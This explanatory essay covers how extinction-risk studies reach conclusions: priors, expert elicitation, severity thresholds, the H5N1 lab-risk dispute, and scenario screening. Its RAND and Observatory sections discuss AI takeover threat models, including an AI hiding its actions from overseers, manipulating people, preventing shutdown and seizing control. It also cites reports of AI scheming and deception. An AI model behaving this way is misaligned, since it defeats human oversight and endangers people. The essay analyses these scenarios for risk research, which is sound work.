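# How expert elicitation and scenario screening shape which extinction risks a study reports as plausible

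## How studies of human extinction reach their conclusions

Researchers from philosophy, epidemiology, climate science, computer science and other fields study whether humanity could die out, what might cause it and how probable that is. The causes they examine include asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). Most research on risk starts by counting past events. An insurer, for example, estimates the chance of a house fire by dividing the number of past fires by the number of houses and years observed. Human extinction has never happened, so every estimate of its probability relies partly on someone's judgement.

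Extinction means the death of every human being. Existential risk covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A global catastrophe is severe worldwide harm short of extinction, though *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, notes that the idea has no single precise definition.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since revised) presents two estimates of human extinction by 2100, a mean of 5% from users of the forecasting site Metaculus and about one in six from the philosopher Toby Ord. But the Metaculus figure includes near-extinction, and Ord's includes permanent losses of human potential that leave people alive, so the estimates may differ partly because they cover different outcomes.

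A scenario describes how a cause leads to an outcome, in enough detail for someone to judge it. For example, "a state releases an engineered virus, it reaches every continent before anyone detects it, and the last isolated groups fail to survive" is a scenario, while "biotechnology" is too broad to be one. Screening cuts a long list of possible scenarios to the few that a study examines. Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining judgements, often probabilities, from people with relevant knowledge.

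### Frequency and degree of belief

Estimates of extinction draw on two common meanings of probability. To a frequentist, a probability is how often something happens over many observed cases, while to a Bayesian it is a degree of belief that a person revises as evidence arrives. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, point out that without a past extinction there is no relative frequency to measure. Even the link between extinction and past events, such as super-eruptions and nuclear near misses, is partly a matter of opinion. The historical record can also make disasters that would have wiped out humanity's ancestors look rarer than they are, because nobody would be here to count them if one had happened.

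That leaves degrees of belief, which have their own difficulty. A Bayesian starts from a prior (the probability held before seeing the evidence) and updates it by a fixed rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 1% chance that a danger is real, another thinks the chance is 0.01%, and both then see evidence that is twice as likely if the danger is real. The first estimate rises to about 2% and the second to about 0.02%. Both researchers have reasoned correctly, but their estimates still differ by a factor of about 100. Enough evidence would bring the estimates together, but there is little evidence about extinction, so they still depend mostly on where each researcher started.

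Many estimates combine counts of past events with opinion. Rowe and Beard break down one such calculation, the engineer Martin Hellman's 2008 estimate of the yearly chance that a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis would end in full-scale nuclear war. Hellman counted three events in fifty years that could have started such a crisis, or 0.06 a year, and one of the three did. He had no past cases to count for the next two steps, from crisis to the first use of a nuclear weapon and from first use to full-scale war. He put the probability of each at 10% to 50%, relying largely on the opinions of people who had taken part in the 1962 crisis. Multiplying the four factors gives between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, and the two based on opinion account for all of that 25-fold range. The result is also a probability of nuclear war, which humanity might well survive, rather than of extinction.

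### The chain of choices

A research team gets from its subject to its headline through a series of choices, roughly in this order:

1. The outcome. The team decides what has to happen: everyone dies, or nine people in ten, or a billion.
2. The long list. It collects possible causes and scenarios.
3. The screen. It cuts the list to the few it can examine closely (RAND's study of AI and extinction examined three).
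4. The experts. It decides whose judgement to seek, and how many people to ask.
5. The question. It fixes the wording and the time period, and decides whether people may revise their answers after seeing what others think, as the Delphi method and the IDEA protocol allow.
6. The aggregation. It turns many answers into one figure, by a mean, a median or some system of weights.
7. The report. It decides what to print: one figure, a range, a ranking, or a verdict such as "plausible".

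A hypothetical study shows how much a result can depend on one step. A team asks nine people for the probability that an engineered pandemic will cause human extinction by 2100. Five virologists answer 0%, 0.01%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 0.1%. Four specialists in biological weapons answer 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. The team reports the median, the middle answer, which is 0.1%.

If the team had taken the mean of the same nine answers, the headline estimate would have been 2%. The median would have been 0.01% if it had invited only the virologists, and 3.5% if it had invited only the weapons specialists. If it had dropped the scenario at the screening stage, on the grounds that no known virus could reach every isolated population, the experts would not have been asked about it. A reader of the report might then conclude that experts see no extinction risk from pandemics.

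Published estimates can vary greatly with the outcome a survey asks about. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* cites an informal survey of participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risk. Their median probability was 5% for a natural pandemic killing more than a billion people before 2100, and 0.05% for one causing human extinction. Both estimates came from the same group and covered the same hazard and period, so the hundredfold difference reflects only the change of outcome.

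The effect of whom a study asks is harder to isolate. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, a threefold difference that comes only from how the answers are aggregated. The organisers of a public event at Harvard later put a similar question to their audience, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of between 40% and 60% before the event. The choice of people explains only part of the difference between the two groups, because the wording had changed slightly, the audience picked from ranges while the researchers typed a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years in between.

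Reporting can distort an estimate. Rowe and Beard give the example of a study that put the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia between 0.001% and 7%, with 90% confidence. They argue that policymakers tend to reduce such a range to a single figure, or to take its width as a sign that nothing is known about the risk and that it can wait. Rowe and Beard conclude instead that an upper end of 7% a year is itself a reason for attention.

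### A review of 67 estimates

Tonn and Stiefel (2013) concluded that none of the high estimates of extinction risk then in circulation rested on a rigorous method. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020, reissued 2024), Beard, Rowe and Fox gathered 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and compared ten methods of producing such claims, including some that nobody had yet tried on existential risk. Some of the claims concern civilisational collapse or lesser catastrophes rather than extinction.

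They rated each method on four criteria: rigour (how well it uses the limited evidence), uncertainty (how well it handles and expresses doubt), accessibility (whether a small research group could apply it), and utility (how much its results help with policy and public communication).

| Method | How it works | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical approaches | Abstract arguments, such as inferring humanity's future from its present place in history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
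| Extrapolation and toy models | Past counts, or a few probabilities multiplied together | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | A diagram of the failures that combine to cause a disaster | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Linked variables, each with probabilities that depend on the others | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | Climate, epidemic or astronomical models put to a new use | High | High | Very low | High |
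| Individual opinion | One person's estimate | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | An average or median of many estimates | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted aggregation | More weight for some people's estimates, for instance those with better records | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation | Training, careful questioning, discussion and revision | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
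| Prediction markets | Prices from bets on the outcome | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The ratings are themselves informal opinions, but the pattern is plausible. The methods that score best on rigour and uncertainty are the ones a small group would struggle to carry out, and when the review appeared, nobody had used Bayesian networks to study existential risk directly.

Of the 66 sources in the review, 45% relied at least partly on the subjective opinion of the author or other people, without direct reference to a specific model, data or analytical argument. This group included every source on AI. Beard and colleagues do not condemn this, since other sciences use expert opinion successfully where evidence is scarce. There are also few alternatives for AI, for which *The Economics of p(doom)* finds no historical precedents or even close analogies. But unaided opinions can differ widely.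 *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites two prominent AI researchers' estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, 99% from Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun.

Beard and colleagues criticise opinions given without visible reasoning. They note that a few hours of training can teach most people to state their own uncertainty reliably, yet few assessors mention having had any. They also found that researchers still repeated weak estimates when sounder ones existed. They mainly recommended wider use of structured elicitation, particularly for AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has since applied it to AI with 272 experts, although they assessed harm within five years rather than extinction.

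### One formula, two answers

Explicit models leave room for judgement too. Beard and colleagues cite two analyses of laboratory research on influenza that used the same simple model but produced probabilities that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

The research involved altering H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as a stand-in for people. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments of this type. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause with an illustrative calculation:

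chance of a pandemic = chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus × chance that the infection then spreads worldwide

They based the first factor on US records, which showed four infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, and took a range for the second from simulations and simple models. They thought the resulting pandemic might kill as many as 1.4 billion people, which would be a global catastrophe as defined above.

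Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret experiments at the Erasmus medical centre in Rotterdam, heard Lipsitch present these figures that December and replied, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." The following month, Fouchier published his own figures in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), starting from the same records and keeping the same two factors.

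| | Average high-containment laboratory (2014) | Erasmus laboratory, ten workers (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Infection, per laboratory-year | At least 0.2% | Below 1 in 1 million |
| Worldwide spread after an infection | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Pandemic, per laboratory-year | 0.01% to 0.1% | Below 1 in 33 billion |

When compared on the same basis, the results differ by a factor of about 40 million, with about 2,000 coming from the chance of infection and 20,000 from the chance of spread. None of the four recorded infections involved a virus, so Fouchier began with a lower infection rate. He then divided it by 10 for airtight cabinets, training and other precautions, and reduced it again for vaccination and antiviral drugs. He divided the chance of spread by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker should shed less virus, by another 100 for quarantine, and by 2 because the virus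 had adapted to ferrets. Published trials support the adjustments for vaccines and drugs. Fouchier acknowledges that the tenfold reduction is an assumption. Together with the three reductions to the chance of spread, it accounts for a factor of 200,000.

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby called the tenfold reduction "arbitrary" and put the first hundredfold reduction nearer five- to eightfold. They also objected that Fouchier had counted some protection twice, since workers in the laboratories behind the 0.2% figure often had vaccines and prompt treatment already. This objection seems right, at least for pathogens with a vaccine. But Fouchier also has a fair point that the 2014 calculation described an average laboratory and left out the safeguards in his. The two sides were therefore not estimating quite the same thing,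 and part of the gap between their estimates may reflect a real difference in risk.

More data of the same kind might not have settled the dispute because, as Rozell (2015) observed in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*, Fouchier and his critics disagreed about what counts as evidence. Fouchier considered recent safety lapses at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention irrelevant because they had caused no infections, involved other pathogens or happened in laboratories unlike his. His critics thought the lapses showed that the procedures he relied on do fail. A far more detailed assessment by Gryphon Scientific later put the annual chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1%, according to Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. That range is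 below what Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate would imply for a whole country's laboratories, but much closer to their estimate than to Fouchier's.

The formula let each side find the other's assumptions and challenge them one at a time, which nobody can do with only a percentage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) deliberately uses this advantage by having experts estimate every parameter of a risk model separately and write down their reasons for each.

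## What counts as extinction, and what counts as showing it is possible

Both sides in the influenza dispute were calculating the same outcome, a pandemic that starts in a laboratory, and neither side's formula extended to extinction. A team that studies extinction sets two standards before it looks at any scenario. The severity threshold is the least harm that will count as the outcome, and the burden of proof is how strong the case for a scenario must be before the team reports it as a threat. Changing either standard can change whether a hazard is reported as a threat, even if no one's view of the hazard changes.

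### How many deaths, and by when

Many thresholds in the literature lie far below extinction. *Extinction of the human species* gives 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage as one mark of a global catastrophe, and the death of 10% of the population as another. With about 8.2 billion people alive, 10 million deaths is roughly one person in 800, and 10% is 820 million people. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, use a much higher threshold and consider only events that kill "all or almost all humans". If killing 99.9% of people counts as "almost all", about 8 million survive, which is comparable to the world's population when farming began. Their descendants might rebuild, in which case the event would have been a global catastrophe rather than extinction.

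A threshold also needs a time limit. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects defining an existential catastrophe simply as human extinction, partly because humanity is bound to die out eventually. For the same reason, a study with no time limit would have to report a 100% probability of extinction.

A study's cut-off date can change which hazards appear in its results. In October 2026, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* published its findings on 17 global threats to health. *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) reports that the Commission found that nuclear war and malicious AI could wipe out humanity before 2100, and that climate breakdown becomes a real extinction risk in later centuries. A list of extinction threats based on these findings would have two entries with a cut-off of 2100 and might have three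 with a cut-off of 2300.

Some studies also require the deaths to occur within a set period. If that period is five years, slow warming may never qualify, however many people it kills over two centuries.

### Why severity belongs inside the probability

In their review of 67 estimates, Beard and colleagues defined the risk from a threat as its probability multiplied by its expected severity, and examined only methods for estimating the probability. They noted that this is enough if severity is fixed at human extinction, but that some of the studies they reviewed set it lower and others did not specify it.

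Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) replied that severity has to enter the calculation earlier. A nuclear war or an asteroid impact can turn out in many ways, so the probability that one happens is not yet the probability of an existential catastrophe. In GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Baum splits the estimate into two factors:

probability of existential catastrophe from an event = P1 × P2

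P1 is the probability that the event happens, and P2 is the probability that, if it does, the harm reaches the threshold. To find P2, an analyst draws up a probability distribution for the event's severity and adds up the part at or above the threshold. Baum follows Beard and colleagues in placing the threshold at the collapse of civilisation, but the method works equally well for extinction.

Suppose an analyst gives nuclear war a 10% chance this century and expects the following outcomes if it happens. The numbers are invented.

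| Share of humanity killed | Chance of this outcome, given a war | Chance of this outcome or worse, given a war (P2) | Chance of this outcome or worse this century (P1 × P2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 60% | 100% | 10% |
| 10% to 50% | 30% | 40% | 4% |
| 50% to 99% | 9% | 10% | 1% |
| Over 99%, with survivors | 0.9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Everyone | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The analyst could truthfully report a 4% risk by counting any war that kills at least a tenth of humanity, or a 0.01% risk by counting only extinction. The two figures differ by a factor of 400, although they come from the same beliefs. The smaller figure also depends entirely on the last row of the distribution, where there is the least evidence.

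P1 and P2 require different research. Hellman's estimate for nuclear war covers only P1. To estimate P2, researchers need to know about harvests, disease and climate after the war, and how well the survivors would cope.

When the threshold is the collapse of civilisation, its location is also uncertain, because nobody knows what share of humanity could die before civilisation failed to recover. Suppose the analyst in the example thinks this point is equally likely to lie at 50% dead or at 99% dead. P2 is then the average of 10% and 1%, or 5.5%, and ten-elevenths of that comes from the possibility that the point lies at 50%. A team could study nuclear weapons for years and still have an estimate that rested mainly on a guess about how many deaths civilisation could recover from.

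Extinction avoids most of this problem because its threshold is almost fixed. That is a good reason for a study to use it, but the study would then exclude an event that left a few million people in permanent misery.

Baum adds that catastrophes happen at different speeds and can overlap, which makes it harder to assign a severity to any one event. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, welcomed the reply but raised concerns about its terms. They pointed out that a definition of "existential catastrophe" can be normative, or dependent on a value judgement. Whether everyone has died is a question of fact, but whether humanity has lost its future prospects depends partly on what one thinks makes a future worth having. Two experts could therefore agree on every physical effect of a war and still give different probabilities of existential catastrophe.

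### Possible, plausible, probable and not ruled out

Researchers who do not give a number usually give a verdict in words, and the common ones make quite different claims.

Calling extinction by some route possible means only that nothing known prevents it. Very unlikely events are also possible, such as a fair coin landing heads a hundred times in a row, so we can infer very little about how worried to be from possibility alone.

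Whether a hazard is reported as "not ruled out" depends on how thoroughly it was investigated as well as on the hazard itself. The phrase means that researchers looked for a decisive obstacle to extinction and did not find one. They might have found one with more time or better data, and a team that barely looked could truthfully report the same result.

A scenario is plausible if someone can describe it step by step, from cause to outcome, and no step looks absurd given present knowledge. "Plausible" has no agreed numerical meaning, and it can mislead because extra detail often makes a story more convincing while making it less probable. A scenario with five necessary steps, each with a 50% chance given the ones before, has a probability of only about 3%.

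"Probable" is the strongest of the four terms and normally means more likely than not. A study can show that an extinction scenario is plausible without coming close to showing that it is probable.

The burden of proof determines what a study must show and what it concludes if the evidence is inconclusive. One team may assume that a hazard cannot cause extinction until someone shows how it could, while another may keep every hazard on its list until someone shows that it could not.

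Critch and Tsimerman accept a low burden of proof. They present their scenarios as possibilities that people can work to avoid, and hope that publishing them will build public support for preventive measures. A low burden suits that aim, since people planning precautions want to hear about a danger before it is proved. It is less useful for deciding which danger deserves money first, because a list of possibilities does not rank them.

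### RAND's search for a counterexample

RAND, an American research organisation with a long history of work on nuclear strategy, set a high bar for both severity and proof in its report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, May 2025). Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that the team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, began as sceptics. They also doubted that forecasts of the probability of extinction, which he says often fall between 0 and 10% by 2100, were much use to policymakers, so they looked for a way AI could cause extinction.

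The team counted only the death of every human as extinction, so societal collapse did not qualify. It hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. It asked whether AI could kill everyone if it tried, and set aside whether it would try. In Baum's terms, this is a study of P2, with an attempt by AI as the initial event. Its findings cannot give a probability of extinction without an estimate of how likely such an attempt is.

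A single sound scenario would refute a hypothesis of this kind, but no number of failed scenarios could prove it, since the next one might succeed. The word "conclusively" also makes refutation harder, because a scenario in which AI only might kill everyone would not refute the hypothesis. Vermeer does not say how the team would recognise a conclusive case. He does say that disproving the hypothesis would mean AI "might pose a real extinction risk", a more modest conclusion than the wording of the hypothesis suggests.

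The team examined how AI might exploit nuclear war, biological pathogens and climate change, which Vermeer describes as major threats that people commonly perceive as existential risks. He mentions that some people expect a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to use nanotechnology, but nanotechnology is not one of the three routes the team examined.

For nuclear war, Vermeer assumes the worst case, in which AI can launch all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. He argues that people are too scattered for the explosions to reach them all, that there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland, and that the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The last argument is weaker than the other two because it shows only that a nuclear winter would be milder than one past disaster, not that people would survive it. In a 2024 assessment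 of catastrophic risks, RAND had already judged that nuclear war was unlikely to threaten extinction.

How lethal a pathogen must be to cause extinction depends heavily on the threshold used. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually restore the species, and notes that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 alive. To leave only 5,000, it would have to kill about 99.99994%. The team nevertheless concluded that engineered pathogens could probably approach total lethality and spread worldwide. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves once they saw the threat.

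The team found that even if ordinary warming accelerated, some regions would remain habitable, perhaps near the poles. But some greenhouse gases are much more potent than carbon dioxide, and Vermeer writes that industry could make enough of them to leave no place on Earth habitable for people.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes several of the report's conclusions, which differ in places from those in Vermeer's article.

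| Route | Report | Vermeer's article |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | "No plausible way" for AI to overcome existing constraints and cause extinction | "Most likely" short of extinction |
| Pathogens | Unable to determine whether extinction is likely, but unable to rule it out | "A plausible extinction threat" |
| Potent greenhouse gases | "A true extinction threat", though AI's part in it is unclear | Enough to make Earth uninhabitable, if AI could evade monitoring and organise production |

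The report and the article differ most on pathogens. The report describes the limits of what the team could establish, while the article makes a claim about the threat itself. Someone who read only the article could come away with a noticeably different idea of what RAND found than someone who read only the report.

The greenhouse-gas route came closest to refuting the hypothesis, and the report calls it "a potential falsification". But The Sociable presents that verdict as applying to the scenario without AI, and quotes the report as saying it is unclear how AI might be instrumental. The team had therefore found a physical means of killing everyone, but had not shown that AI would make much difference to whether anyone used it. The hypothesis was in doubt by the team's own demanding standard, but not clearly refuted. Vermeer's answer to whether AI will one day kill us all is that "it is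 not absurd to say it could".

### Four capabilities

The team also asked what an AI would need in order to succeed. Vermeer lists four things:

1. The objective of causing extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough.
4. The ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

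He writes that an AI would fail without all four, but thinks it plausible that someone could create one that has them all, perhaps unintentionally. Developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have observed systems with a capacity for scheming and deception.

The list of capabilities depends heavily on RAND's choice of complete extinction as the threshold. If a pandemic killed 99% of humanity, most of the people who run power stations and data centres would be dead, and an AI that relied on them would probably stop working. That would be too late to prevent a global catastrophe, but it could prevent extinction, because the AI would still have to reach the isolated survivors. The list includes the fourth capability for this reason.

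Intent matters for a similar reason. The report concludes that extinction would not be plausible in any of the three scenarios unless "an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". The actor could presumably be a person. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides the danger from AI into two broad paths, misuse by people and loss of human control. On the misuse path, a human group could use AI as a tool, so the objective, which is the first item on Vermeer's list, need not come from the AI.

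Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that a catastrophe requires neither hostility nor explicit intent to harm. They expect it to come from several interacting causes, including misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended), harmful use, failures within organisations and competition to deploy new systems. Much of the apparent contradiction with RAND comes from a difference in threshold. As well as extinction, Sienicki and Sienicki count irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, neither of which would require finding and killing the last survivors.

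Part of the contradiction remains. RAND assumed an intent to kill everyone and asked whether the attempt could succeed. Its finding that extinction could not happen by accident applies only to three specific routes, not to every way an indifferent AI might transform the planet.

According to Axios, AI would have to become much better at pursuing long plans by itself, concealing its actions from the people overseeing it, getting into real-world systems and preventing anyone from switching it off before it could escape human control. RAND's list also includes concealment and access, but it adds the objective of extinction and the ability to survive without human maintainers, neither of which an AI needs to escape human control. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing a loss of control, but adds that AI agents have recently acted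 autonomously and maliciously in ways that resemble what some people fear.

### The critics' case

The month after RAND published, the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of these risks, responded with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The Observatory objected that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three routes. It said the researchers had tried to predict the plans of something vastly more intelligent than themselves.

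The objection is sound against anyone who treats the study as proof that AI cannot cause extinction, because examining three routes could never prove that. It is weaker against the team's findings on those routes, two of which the team could not rule out. It applies more strongly to Vermeer's claim that an AI without all four capabilities would fail, since he states the claim generally but the team derived it from three cases.

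The objection has a limit, because no study can examine a route that nobody has thought of. If unknown routes count as evidence of danger, no result could be reassuring. One commenter on the Observatory's post argued that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for an example of another strategy.

The Observatory's other main objection is that AI would take control first, by force, by manipulating what people believe or by hiring them to do its work. Extinction could follow later, by any means and over any length of time. The Observatory argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. It gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and led the country to surrender. On this view, extinction would be much easier to cause than RAND assumed, because nobody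 would have to kill 8 billion people who could still resist.

The Rotterdam figure is a poor guide to how hard it would be to take over the world. It leaves out the days of fighting before the surrender and the army that occupied the country afterwards. The Dutch also regained their independence five years later, so the example shows a loss of control that was neither permanent nor fatal to the population. Baum's formula suggests what is missing:

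probability of extinction through loss of control = probability that people lose control × probability that extinction then follows

The Observatory argues mainly about the first factor. On the second, it says extinction could follow "if desired". That condition matches the first capability on RAND's list, the objective of causing extinction.

Even so, the argument exposes a weakness in RAND's assessment. Vermeer calls each scenario "immensely challenging", and much of the challenge comes from people who monitor factories, isolate themselves from disease and stop maintaining machines when society collapses. An AI already in control would face far less difficulty from these sources. It would have access to physical systems and human labour, and could take its time building machines to replace its human maintainers. RAND's four requirements might all still apply, but three would be much easier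 to meet.

A commenter on the Observatory's post defended RAND, saying it had deliberately limited its scope to techniques capable of causing extinction and that bringing in loss of control unfairly changed the question. The Observatory replied that whoever controls a population can do whatever they want with it, as many historical genocides have shown. The defence is fair to the study's findings, since a team may choose a narrow question. But a narrower question yields less evidence about whether AI could cause extinction by any path, and most readers would take the title of Vermeer's article to refer to that broader question.

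The two sides also disagree about what to do. Vermeer rejects halting AI development as a precaution, because people value its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". He favours cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. In his reply to Beard and colleagues, Baum argues that only some decisions require a probability, which helps to separate these proposals. Better pandemic surveillance is worth having whatever the chance of extinction, so a study of what is feasible is enough to support it. Weighing the benefits of AI against extinction does require a probability, because the answer depends on whether the risk is one in ten or one in a million, and RAND chose not to estimate that risk.

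### How a verdict changes in the retelling

The Observatory describes RAND as finding extinction "highly unlikely" by all three routes, but Vermeer calls pathogens a plausible extinction threat and says that potent greenhouse gases could be enough to cause it. The Observatory also gives the main conclusion as "it is very hard for AI to kill us all", omitting the qualification in Vermeer's sentence that this outcome is "not completely out of the realm of possibility". The critics were attacking a more confident claim than Vermeer's, although his article's generally sceptical tone makes the misreading understandable.

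ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* makes a similar change, stating in its headline that AI "probably won't kill us all" and describing extinction as "highly unlikely". It names pandemics as the bigger threat and lists climate change as an unlikely route. Vermeer had said that causing extinction would be very hard, which doesn't mean it is improbable. Climbing Everest is very hard, and hundreds of people do it every year. The probability that someone completes a hard task depends on who attempts it, how often and with what abilities, and RAND had set aside the question of attempts.

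Williams (2026), in *Humanity could become extinct by 2100*, reports that two of the Lancet Commission's 17 threats, nuclear war and the use of AI to develop biological weapons, could cause extinction in the most extreme scenarios, and that the experts consider the probability low. The headline mentions only the possibility. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, uses the phrase "extinction potential", which is closer to the finding but doesn't indicate how likely extinction is.

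The Commission and RAND broadly agree on engineered disease but seem to contradict each other on nuclear war. The Commission lists nuclear war as a possible cause of extinction, while RAND found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. This is partly because they set different burdens of proof. The Commission can list a threat because of its most extreme scenario, while RAND required a plausible one, and Vermeer's "most likely" leaves a small chance that he is wrong. They may also disagree about famine, which Williams names as the way a nuclear war could threaten the whole species. A famine could kill billions of people and still leave survivors wherever farming or fishing remained possible. To justify the word "extinction", the Commission's extreme scenario would have to include the deaths of people in those places too.

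## How the list of scenarios is drawn up and cut down

The Lancet Commission chose 17 threats to examine, and RAND chose three routes. The World Academy of Art and Science has charted 37 reports and 11 books that each cover several global risks, and observes that the top-ranked risks vary from one report to another. Some of that variation reflects disagreement about the dangers, but some comes from how each team built its list and what it then removed.

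### Four ways to build a list

A team that starts from published literature picks out the risks that recur in it. Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong?*, an online review of risk lists, describes how Sepasspour (2023) reviewed 31 books and 7 reports and found eight risks that came up most often: AI, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, near-Earth objects, nuclear weapons, pandemics and supervolcanic eruptions. Anyone can repeat a search like this and check the result. But counting mentions measures how much attention a risk gets rather than how dangerous it is, and it misses any hazard that nobody has written about.

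A sponsor or a law can also supply the list. This saves time and can push researchers to study a hazard that has hardly any literature, but the list tends to omit hazards its drafters were not worried about. In Existential Crunch's comparison of five countries' national risk assessments, Switzerland's covers near-Earth objects and the United Kingdom's does not, although an asteroid big enough to threaten extinction would endanger both countries equally. The same review cites Boyd and Wilson's 2020 search of United Nations documents, which found that nuclear war made up 69% of explicit mentions of existential risk, while AI, synthetic biology and supervolcanic eruptions got little or no attention. If UN members wrote a mandate from their existing concerns, it would mostly direct researchers to study nuclear war.

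A complete classification starts from a principle for dividing up everything that could happen. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), Avin and colleagues sort scenarios by the critical system they damage (seven kinds), how the harm spreads worldwide (three ways) and how prevention fails (four levels), which gives 84 possible combinations. If a combination has no known scenario, it may be impossible, or nobody may have thought of one yet, so researchers can use the gaps to look for missed scenarios. They still have to imagine the scenarios themselves, and the classification doesn't show how likely each one is.

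The remaining method is to ask experts for suggestions. In a 2024 horizon scan by Dal Prá and colleagues, 32 scientists proposed 96 global problems that they thought others were overlooking, then cut the list to the 15 that most of them considered important. The 15 include a chain of satellite collisions that makes low Earth orbit unusable, and the rapid warming that would follow if a programme to cool the planet suddenly stopped. Neither is among Sepasspour's eight. Experts can raise a danger before there is a body of research on it, but only if one of them knows of it or can imagine it. A majority vote also favours issues that many of them already recognise, so a danger that only one of the 32 understood could easily have been among the 81 they dropped.

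### From 34 challenges to twelve risks

Most studies mix these methods. One of the best documented is the Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong. The Foundation is a Swedish organisation that promotes work on global risks. Pamlin and Armstrong looked for risks with a potentially "infinite" impact, their term for the end of civilisation or of all human life, and they published the stages of their selection:

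1. **Finding surveys.** Seth Baum led a literature review that produced a bibliography of 178 books and reports. From these the team identified 40 publications that surveyed at least three global challenges.
2. **Coding.** Only 22 of the 40 were available at the time. The team searched each for mentions of any global challenge, along with ten annual risk reports from the World Economic Forum, which it treated as one source. This produced a list of 34 challenges.
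3. **Impact filter.** The team kept a challenge only if some published estimate indicated that its impact could be infinite.
4. **Influence filter.** It kept a challenge only if people could affect its probability or its impact.
5. **Check against organisations.** It compared the result with the priorities of 19 organisations that work on several global challenges, to make sure nothing important was missing.
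6. **Expert review.** Two workshops, one with risk experts in Oxford and one with financial experts in London, discussed what to add or remove.

The team coded mentions generously, counting a book's general discussion of nuclear weapons as a mention of nuclear war, so most of the cutting happened at the filters. The experts in the workshops removed nothing and added one scenario, global system collapse, even though little research existed to verify how bad it could be. They had in effect overruled the literature filter, which shows that a later stage can add back a risk that an earlier one left out if a participant argues for it.

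The final twelve were extreme climate change, nuclear war, global pandemic, ecological catastrophe, global system collapse, major asteroid impact, supervolcano, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, AI, unknown consequences, and future bad global governance. Pamlin and Armstrong write that none of the twelve is likely to have an infinite impact directly, and that some physically cannot. They expected the worst harm to come from a chain of events in which a disaster destabilises society, civilisation collapses, and the survivors perhaps fail to recover.

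### Three grounds for leaving a risk out

Pamlin and Armstrong rejected a risk if its impact was too limited, if no effective countermeasure existed, or if another item on the list already covered it.

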